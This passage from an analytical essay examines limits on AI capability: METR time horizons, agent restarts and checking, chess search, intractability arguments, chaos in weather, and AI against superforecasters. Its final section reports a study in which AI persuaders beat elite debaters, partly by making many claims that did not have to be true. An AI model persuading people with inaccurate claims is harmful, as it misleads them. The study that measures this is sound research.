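0.6 × 2^(−t/1080) + 0.4 × 2^(−t/30)

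with t in minutes. This comes to 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 289 minutes, which are exactly the two measured horizons.

A falling curve can therefore appear even if the agent's failure rate stays constant during each task. The proportions here are invented to fit, and others would fit as well, so the match doesn't prove that METR's tasks divide this way.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon and the success curve has the shape METR assumes, a mixture of constant failure rates can always produce that curve. Failure rates that rise within each task can produce it too. Opus 4.5's ratio is 0.09, so we can't tell from its horizons alone whether it does better or worse as a task goes on.

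Comparing two runs of a task with one run of a task twice as long can show whether an agent's failure rate changes as it works. If the rate is constant, succeeding in both runs is as hard as completing the longer task. If the rate rises, the longer task is harder, because the agent is more likely to fail in the second half. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's published runs and found no model whose failure rate clearly fell. For the five strongest models on the original tasks, the rate seemed to rise. On the newer version of the tasks, this result disappeared when Zhao kept only those for which METR had timed people directly. The method also assumes that long tasks differ from short ones only in length, which METR's data can't confirm. Whether agents get worse during a task is therefore still unknown, and finding out would take experiments that stop the same task at several different points.

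People's success rate falls more slowly with task length than Ord's rule predicts, even though people tire. In METR's data, they completed about half the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at recovering from mistakes. He also notes that the figures combine people of different ability, which would flatten the curve just as a mixture of tasks does.

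### How long the tasks are now

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added tasks and new testing software in January. According to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a forum summary, Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), Mythos Preview was the last point on METR's plot.

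METR is running out of tasks because it didn't build them for agents this capable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 that took between one and four hours. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) puts the usual margin of error for time horizons at a factor of two in each direction, and larger for recent models. It reports having "no idea" whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Horizons vary even more by subject. They were similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve viewing a screen and operating a computer, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly.

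The same proportional increase in time horizon may not represent the same progress everywhere on the plot either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI systems as tasks taking 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and no reasonable correction would reduce a 16-hour horizon to the 4 minutes they give for GPT-4.

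The longest projects now go well beyond METR's tasks, though with human help. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The port covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days, an average of nearly 49,000 lines a day. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and sells the model, so he is not a neutral source. Andrew Kelley is not neutral either, because he created Zig. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), he recalls Sumner as someone who moved fast, learned a great deal and produced mediocre engineering.

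Some outside evidence suggests that the result works. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched the copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on his computer and found the names of 563 source files in the new language. He concluded that the translated Bun was already running on millions of devices. Even so, the port doesn't show that Fable 5 has an 11-day time horizon, because the project didn't depend on one unbroken chain of correct steps. An expert directed the work, and a translation is unusually easy to check because the old program shows what the new one should do. Willison also points to Sumner's trial runs and his use of adversarial review, in which the reviewer's job is to find faults.

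### Starting again with a fresh copy

An agent with a cluttered context window can be restarted with a new one, whereas a tired doctor has to sleep. Restarting deletes the history, which removed much of the self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. Whether it helps depends on how the failure rate changes during a task, which Zhao left open. If the rate rises, a fresh copy begins again at a low rate. If it is constant, restarting changes nothing. If it falls, restarting is harmful, and *On economics of A(S)I agents*, a forum post, warns that each fresh agent would return to the high failure rate of the early stages. That warning relies on falling failure-rate curves, which a mixture of easy and hard tasks could also explain.

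A fresh copy starts with no information about the work so far, so someone or something has to write notes for it. Laban and colleagues tried having the user repeat every earlier fact in each new message. This raised GPT-4o's score from 59 to 65, compared with 93 when it received the full instruction at the start. Repeating everything once at the end raised it to 77, but in a real conversation nobody knows which message will be the last. Notes can also do harm. In Serval's experiment, mistakes about repeated codes appeared within 25 steps in every run when the rules were restated before each step, whereas a list of the codes already seen reduced such mistakes. Good notes contain what the next step needs and little else, but it is hard to judge in advance what that will be.

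Checking is the most powerful remedy because it stops errors from compounding. *Agent economics* (2026), another forum post, gives the example of an agent that completes a one-hour task half the time and so, on Ord's rule, a four-hour task about 6% of the time. It would need 16 attempts on average to complete the four-hour task, or 64 hours of work. If the task is instead split into four one-hour stages, and each is checked and repeated until it is right, each stage takes two attempts on average. The whole task then takes eight hours of work, plus the time spent checking.

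This assumes that the checks never miss anything. If they miss one faulty stage in ten, about 68% of the finished tasks will be sound, and if they miss half, only 20% will be. The quality of the checking can therefore matter more than the quality of the work.

Another copy of the same model is an inexpensive checker but not an independent one, because copies tend to fail at the same tasks. Nguyen and Fithian looked at repeated attempts at METR's tasks and found that the model had succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. Zhao reports that the figure would have been about 60% if the attempts had been independent. A copy that can't do a task may also not recognise a wrong answer to it. A fresh context window removes the clutter of a long run but doesn't change the model's weights. Tests that don't depend on the model's judgement, such as running the program, avoid this weakness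 where they are available.

Retrying also works only if a failed attempt does little damage. An agent can discard faulty code and begin again, but if it has already sent a payment or deleted the only copy of a file, a new instance of the agent will start from a worse position than the first.

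## What can no finite mind compute or predict?

Some calculations would take longer than the sun will last, and no measurement can determine some outcomes in advance. A fresh copy of an AI system or a careful checker doesn't help with either. Several authors have argued from such cases that AI systems will reach a limit, and some of them put that limit at or below the human level.

Economists traditionally described a rational person as someone who considers every available action and picks the one with the highest expected value:

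expected value of an action = sum over all outcomes of (value of the outcome × its probability given the action)

Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, objected in the 1950s that nobody has the time or knowledge to do this. He thought people satisfice, meaning they take the first option that is good enough. His general idea, that limits on thinking change what it is rational to do, became known as bounded rationality. AI researchers had the same difficulty with programs that must act in real time, and they proposed a standard called bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) applies this standard to people by treating the brain as the machine. This gives Griffiths's defence of mental shortcuts a general basis.

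Suppose someone is looking for a flat and scores each one they view from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. Each viewing takes time and trouble equivalent to 2 points. The best policy is to take the first flat that scores above 80. On average, this takes five viewings and finds a flat that scores 90, or 80 after subtracting 10 points for the viewings. If each viewing took a hundredth as much time and trouble, the best policy would be to take the first flat that scores above 98, and the average result after subtracting for the viewings would also be 98. Another hundredfold reduction would raise that result only to 99.8.

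Any finite reasoner must eventually stop searching, so AI systems have limits too. If a machine needs fewer resources than a person to do the same reasoning, it can search for longer, but how much it gains depends on how much the person's answer could still be improved.

### Searching ahead in chess

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. If we count each side's turn as one move, a program that looks d moves ahead and considers everything must examine about 35^d positions. At a billion positions a second, looking eight moves ahead takes 38 minutes, and looking twelve ahead takes 107 years. A computer a million times faster can look further by only

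ln(1,000,000) ÷ ln(35) ≈ 3.9 moves

That is about two more moves for each side, or four in total. The extra computing power still helps in chess, because a player only has to see further than the opponent. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson, who helped build the chess machine Belle, tested versions of a program that differed only in how far they looked ahead by playing them against each other. Each extra move added very roughly 200 rating points, though the gains got smaller at greater depths. Even at 100 rating points a move, a program that looked four moves further ahead would score about 91% against the slower one.

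Programs also don't have to examine every position. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level, and then finds that a second move would let the opponent take its queen for nothing. It can drop the second move without looking at the opponent's other replies, because that move is already worse. This pruning never changes the program's choice. If the program always tries the best moves first, it needs to examine only about 2 × 35^(d/2) positions. The twelve-move search then takes under four seconds instead of 107 years. No program orders its moves that well, but a good guess about which moves to try first gives much of the benefit.

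A search that stops before the end of the game also needs a way to judge the positions it reaches. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined around 200 million positions a second and judged them by rules that its engineers had largely tuned by hand. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to judge positions by playing against itself. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish, the leading conventional program, but won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match between them. In 2024, DeepMind researchers trained a network that chose its moves without searching and reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people.

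Much of the computation in these later programs happened during training. The network without search, for instance, learned from positions that Stockfish had analysed. Exponential growth still prevents anyone from solving chess by brute force, but programs could pass the best human players without solving it, because those players were a long way from perfect play.

### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

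Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, n. At a billion steps a second, a method that takes n³ steps solves a problem of size 100 in a thousandth of a second, while a method that takes 2^n steps needs about 40 trillion years. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that creating a human-like mind by learning from data is intractable.

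They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has much better conditions than any real company. She can repeatedly draw examples from a distribution D, which pairs situations with the ways people behave in them. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

probability of a human-like choice ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

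Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours, and |B_s| is the number that people might show in situation s, so the fraction is the score for guessing at random. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, and it may shrink as situations become more complex, as long as it shrinks no faster than some power of n. Dr Ingenia only has to succeed with a probability that isn't negligible.

The proof connects her task to an abstract puzzle. A solver receives samples, each a string of n bits with a one-bit label, and a promise that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does appreciably better than chance. The solver has to say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable, given assumptions that almost all his colleagues accept. If Dr Ingenia had a fast method, the solver could run it on the samples and test the resulting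 program on new ones. A score clearly above one half would mean that a perfect program exists, and a score near one half would mean that it doesn't. Her method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, so under those assumptions it can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that errs in exponentially many situations, even if it seems human in casual use.

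In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) found a gap in the argument. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human mental abilities.) The description of Dr Ingenia's task defines D as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof lets D be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Some of these come from cryptographic functions designed to be unpredictable, which a method for learning human behaviour doesn't need to predict.

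Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no program can feasibly learn to label those photographs, but a neural network learned to do so in 2012. The proof would also show that no program can feasibly learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

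So the proof depends on assuming that Dr Ingenia's method must work for every distribution. Without that assumption, the theorem shows only that some things are too hard to learn, which computer scientists already knew. Intractable problems can have many manageable cases. For example, finding the shortest round trip through a set of points is an intractable problem, but in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest.

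To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and then argue that this particular distribution is hard to learn. They would also have to account for inductive bias, which may let a learner succeed where a blind search fails. One possible repair is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so their behaviour must include the hard cases. Guerzhoy replies that people may only ever use algorithms close to those already known, and that some hard cases are uninteresting. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key, but we learn little about the person's mind from that. He claims only that whether human behaviour is learnable remains an open question.

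Even a sound proof would be about how closely a system resembles people, which is different from how well it achieves goals. AlphaZero often chose moves that no grandmaster would have considered, and it would have lost more games if it had played like a grandmaster.

### Can anyone model a complex system?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith (2026) argue for impossibility on different grounds in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, which restates and defends the case they first made in a 2022 book. They argue that computers can only run algorithms, and that an algorithm must implement an adequate mathematical model of a system to reproduce its behaviour. Human intelligence, they say, comes from a complex system, meaning one that keeps evolving, exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on context and has no fixed set of possible states. They believe mathematics can model such systems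 only partially, and conclude that no machine will ever have general intelligence.

The formal part of their argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the mean wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player who wins and loses equally often ends up poorer. If players start with £100, their expected wealth after 100 rounds is about £13,000, while the typical player has 52 pence. Someone who knew only the average across the crowd would badly misjudge what would happen to any one player.

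A machine learning system minimises its errors on past examples. The mathematical guarantee that it will also do well on new examples assumes that they come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never satisfies this assumption, because people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that past examples don't include.

Landgrebe and Smith also reply to two common objections. The first is that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. Mathematicians have proved this, but the proof doesn't show that training will find the right network, or that intelligence is a fixed function at all. The second is that the brain is a physical system, and a computer can in principle simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the mind is physical, but they argue that simulating the brain would require the equations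 and starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody could obtain.

William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist who is a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, replied to the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He distinguishes not knowing how to do something from having a proof that it can't be done. Nobody knows how to model complex systems fully with current mathematics, but that doesn't prove that no future mathematics could do it. Alan Turing did prove an impossibility in 1936, when he showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, because assuming that one exists leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof. They rule out the necessary revolution in mathematics partly by citing the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, which Rapaport calls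 an appeal to authority.

Rapaport also denies that anyone needs a complete model. A balloonist can fly without tracking every atom of gas in the balloon, and the extra detail would only be a distraction. We should judge a self-driving car by whether it has fewer serious accidents than human drivers, who aren't perfect either. People act on partial models all the time, so he asks why a machine couldn't do the same.

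This second reply seems to me to be the decisive one, since a missing guarantee of success isn't a guarantee of failure. 

Landgrebe and Smith predict that models will be unable to cope with sequences of tokens that are absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false. In the adding experiment described earlier, GPT-5 correctly added long lists of numbers from randomly paired words, and those lists can't have been in its training data. The prediction is more plausible for new kinds of situation, but then it is a forecast that experiments can test rather than a theorem.

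Landgrebe and Smith's evidence from benchmarks is mixed. They cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of a benchmark for fixing software faults. The auditors examined 138 problems that a strong model couldn't solve reliably and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that marked correct solutions as wrong. These flaws make models look worse than they are, but the auditors also found that models could reproduce some published solutions from memory, which makes them look better. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad benchmarks can't prove their thesis, and that language models are very effective at writing software if someone reviews the output carefully.

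### Chaos and the weather

Some systems are hard to predict even when their equations are known. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every d days, then

error after t days = initial error × 2^(t/d)

If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Another thousandfold improvement adds another ten days. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that this limit applies to any intelligence. Instruments have limited precision, calculations involve rounding, and at the smallest scales heat and quantum effects add uncertainty that nobody can remove.

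Heninger (2023) gives the example of pinball. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round disks on the table. Twelve bounces multiply it by about 244 million, enough to turn an uncertainty the size of an atom into one the size of a disk, so no player could plan a thirteenth bounce at launch.

Weather is the best-studied case. Heninger and Johnson estimate that simulations become useless after about ten days, and the traditional estimate of the theoretical limit is two weeks. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum post, is therefore too pessimistic in saying that we can't predict the weather more than three days ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week estimate to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere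 doubled every five days. In later simulations, the limit was about 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts with slightly different starting points can give some skill up to about 23 days.

The limit may be stricter than the doubling formula suggests. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features of the weather grow faster than errors in large ones. Suppose an error takes four days to spread from medium-sized weather systems to the largest, two days to reach the medium-sized ones from those half as big, one day for the step below that, and so on. The total is

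4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 8 days

On these invented numbers, even measuring ever smaller features would never extend the forecast beyond eight days.

Machine learning has improved weather forecasts within their existing range. A physical model calculates the motion of the air from equations. A machine-learned model is trained on decades of past weather to predict the next few hours, then uses each prediction to make the next. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a machine-learned model, AIFS, alongside its physical one. The Centre reported that AIFS did better on many measures, by up to 20%, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. However, the physical model worked on a finer grid, and AIFS still relied on the Centre's existing system to estimate the current weather. Cutting errors by a fifth also doesn't extend a forecast very far,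 because it delays the point at which the error reaches any given size by only about a third of the time the error takes to double.

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit using GraphCast, a machine-learned weather model from Google DeepMind. They made forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020, and for each one they repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions until the forecast matched the weather that had followed. This reduced the error at ten days by an average of 86%. In 61 forecasts with longer adjustment, some skill lasted 33 days.

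These were not real forecasts, because finding the right starting conditions required data on the weather that followed. The adjustments may have compensated for faults in GraphCast as well as errors in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21%, after four days. Their version of GraphCast also used a coarse grid that leaves out the small features that Lorenz's argument depends on. The experiment is a good reason to doubt that two weeks is a hard limit for large weather patterns, but nobody knows how to find such starting conditions in time to use them.

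An unpredictable system can still have predictable statistics. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Manchester on a particular day next year, but the usual number of wet days is well known. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems the statistics also change unpredictably. They think parts of human behaviour may be unpredictable too, which would make people harder to manipulate.

Good plans often don't need long predictions. A pinball player can't foresee the thirteenth bounce but can watch the ball and use the flippers when it comes down. One reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* similarly argued that a capable system would look for plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, another forum post, argues that chaos limits what an AI system could do but wouldn't stop it from outsmarting humanity. *Exponential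 AI takeoff is a myth* concludes instead that AI probably can't go far beyond a very intelligent person who remembers all human knowledge. But unpredictability alone can't establish that limit, because people may still be far from the best plans available.

### Do these limits separate people from machines?

The search tree in chess grows as fast for a grandmaster as for a program. People cope by considering very few moves. Programs now consider more moves than people do and are better at choosing which ones to consider.

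If learning human behaviour were intractable for every possible method, it would be intractable for children too. Yet children learn to behave like people in about twenty years, presumably because they inherit biases from evolution that make the learning easier, as Griffiths suggests. The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues doesn't settle whether engineers can find biases that work as well. Engineers can also start from an enormous record of human behaviour, which wasn't available to evolution.

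Landgrebe and Smith are the only ones here whose argument depends on a real difference between brains and machines. They say the brain can respond suitably to situations it was not prepared for. But a brain is a physical object, so if they are right, a physical object can do this in a world that nobody can fully model. The obstacle for machines would have to be that engineers can build only what they can model. Yet evolution built brains without modelling anything, and training produces abilities that no engineer knows how to write down. Landgrebe and Smith would call a trained network a partial model, but they do not quantify how good partial models can become.

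Chaos limits what both people and machines can predict. During the First World War, the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson spent about six weeks calculating a six-hour weather forecast by hand, and the result was badly wrong. Computers have since extended useful forecasts to about ten days. This gives machines a large advantage over a person calculating by hand, but none over a forecaster who can use the same computer.

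## In which tasks is there room to do better than skilled people?

Chaos in the atmosphere limits both human weather forecasters and AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think many important tasks have similar limits. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that people are slower than machines but argue that few real tasks need fast reactions or long chains of rapid calculation. When a task does, as in running a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automated tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest.

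They also argue that in many tasks the irreducible error is large and trained people have already removed most of the rest. If so, an AI system could reason far better than any person and still barely outperform trained people at these tasks. On this view, chess is a misleading example because it depends heavily on speed and involves very little luck.

They made two predictions that events could prove wrong. They wrote that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". By trained humans they meant "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They predicted the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They admitted that the predictions were a little vague, because they didn't know how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as limited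 patience when persuading or poor calibration when forecasting. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time.)

### What a perfect forecaster would score

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score. They count an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, subtract the forecaster's probability, and square the result, so lower scores are better. Suppose every event in a set truly has a 70% chance. A perfect forecaster says 70% each time, and scores 0.3² = 0.09 when the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 when it doesn't. The average is

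0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

Nobody can do better on these events in the long run, so 0.21 is the irreducible error. In general, if the true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the average score is

q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term comes from the unpredictability of the events, and the second from the forecaster's error. Someone who says 80% about the same events scores 0.22 on average, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On events like these, a forecaster who knows everything that can be known scores only 0.04 better than one who knows nothing.

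In practice nobody knows the true chances. Suppose half of the events really have a 95% chance and the other half 45%, but most people can't tell them apart. They say 70% about all of them, which makes them perfectly calibrated, and they score 0.21. An expert who can tell the two groups apart scores

½ × (0.95 × 0.05) + ½ × (0.45 × 0.55) ≈ 0.15

Error that looks irreducible to one forecaster may therefore be reducible for another who has better information or analyses it better. This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim hard to establish, because we can't infer the lowest possible error from good human scores.

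A 2010 study that Daniel Reeves co-authored, which Scott Alexander discusses in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, suggests that some forecasts have little room for improvement. It found that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football games and 6% on film takings. The football model used little more than which team was at home and how many games each side had won. If crowds betting their own money can barely improve on that, there may be little other information that would help.

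Alexander replies that sport is a special case, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. The football markets improved on guessing 50% by about 0.04 Brier points, which is also the most anyone could gain in the 70% example. Professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus, who mostly answer geopolitical questions, improve on it by about 0.13. The 2010 study had tried to address this objection by looking only at games between winning and losing teams, and even there the market's typical error was 13.0 points of the final score, against 13.5 for the simple model.

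Alexander then estimates how good a forecaster could possibly be. He assumes that the best possible AI system will improve on top human forecasters by as much as some earlier advance improved on its predecessor, such as the step from simple models to prediction markets. For events that a market rates at 50% and that go on to happen, the ideal system would give an average probability of 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on which earlier advance he uses. If the system is well calibrated, that would reduce the Brier score on questions the market rates at 50% from 0.25 to between 0.19 and 0.23. Alexander admits that the method isn't convincing. But although he gives 70% odds to AI systems going far beyond the best people, he still expects at least three quarters of the error on these questions to remain.

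### AI systems against superforecasters

Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters, the top performers in forecasting tournaments, could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. There is therefore much room to improve on most people's forecasts, but people disagree about how much room there is to improve on those of superforecasters.

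Metaculus (2026) reported in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models, and projected that the models would pass them by mid-2027. Specially built systems, which usually combine commercial language models with software that guides them through a long research process, got close sooner. In the spring Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and AI systems, people took the first two places and an AI system came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that during the summer contest, forecasters on the site gave an AI system a 15% chance of winning. An AI system won on 5 September, and others came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

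A single cup is weak evidence because it has only about fifty questions. If fifty unrelated events each had a 70% chance of happening, then more than one time in five, a forecaster who said 80% for all of them would get a better Brier score than one who correctly said 70%. Several AI systems finishing near the top is stronger evidence than one winning, although systems built on similar models may get lucky together. The cup also lasted only four months, and its human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world.

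ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has far more questions. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Superforecasters had been clearly ahead in October 2025. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, they scored 0.081 then, and GPT-4.5, the model it compares them with, scored 0.101. The top system in July came from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time, so the result is compatible with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it.

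The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects to this estimate. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it isn't neutral. Its more important objection is that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams that discuss and revise them. It cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals.

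The institute also suspects that some AI systems copy the betting markets. Systems can see a market price for many ForecastBench questions, and the institute had previously found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the benchmark's entries with those prices on 11 August. Of the entries with enough settled questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest. A market price combines the judgements of many people with money at stake, and now of some bots, so it is a reasonable stand-in for a large team with simple tools. On this evidence, neither the best AI system nor the typical superforecaster does better than such a team.

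Some AI systems have nevertheless made money from the same kind of market. One of the developers of Preseen, an AI forecaster, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in the site's history, so it isn't typical. It doesn't contradict Dominus's finding, because a benchmark grades a forecaster on every question, while a trader can choose to bet only where the price looks wrong. Alexander adds that an AI system can search hundreds of markets a week for such errors, which a person wouldn't have time to do.

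Speed can be an advantage even in tasks that don't need fast reactions. Forecasting an election, for example, rewards reading a great deal before the deadline. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a human forecaster who works with Preseen, says that AI systems have worse judgement than people. But people often rely on judgement because the proper analysis would take too long. An AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take this forecaster a week, and Preseen's system has read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question.

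Speed is also part of how well a system achieves a goal. The Hindustan Times article says that a forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. If the two forecasts are equally accurate, the AI system already achieves the goal better.

Forecasts of AI progress give reason to doubt that top forecasters are near the lowest achievable error. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. He counts among their failures a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. Random error should go in both directions, so an error that keeps going in one direction looks reducible. Some experts reply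 that all AI capabilities rise together, so these misses amount to one large mistake and are weak evidence about forecasting in general. Alexander also warns that AI forecasters haven't proved themselves on long-term questions, or on conditional ones such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones.

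Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was particularly about teams with simple automated tools, and neither the Metaculus Cup nor ForecastBench matched AI systems against such a team. Good Judgment has an open invitation to the leading AI companies to hold a proper contest, but none has replied, according to its *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*. So the first prediction hasn't failed, but trained individuals no longer have a clear lead. Alexander expects the next year or two to show whether AI systems level off near the human level or keep improving.

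### AI systems against debaters and fundraisers

AI has a clearer lead in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 typed conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of persuader they had. They compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about a neutral subject.

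The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

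| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of the persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

Even the most persuasive person in the first two experiments, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of only 9.9 points. AI systems were also better at winning over opponents. Of the participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

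The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each. The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and took under a second. To test whether length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed some AI systems to the debaters' pace and shortened their messages to match. These systems made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Earlier experiments had also suggested that messages persuade mainly through the facts they contain. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises several of them and notes that studies disagree about whether tailoring a message to the individual helps much.

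The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

The results from the slowed-down AI systems give Narayanan and Kapoor some support. At the same speed and length, the systems argued no better than skilled people, which is what we would expect if the quality of human argument were already near its limit. But people can't write 300 words a second, so in a real typed conversation speed limits them more than it limits an AI system. Persuasion was one of the two areas where Narayanan and Kapoor thought such human limitations would hardly matter.

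The comparison was also less fair to the humans because Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, to keep out AI-written text, and prevented human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. A fundraiser in an ordinary office could keep a file of prepared paragraphs and paste them in seconds. This is the kind of simple tool that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. It might close a good part of the gap, since the number of claims seems to matter so much. The debaters' coaching tool didn't serve this purpose, because they could use it only before the conversations.

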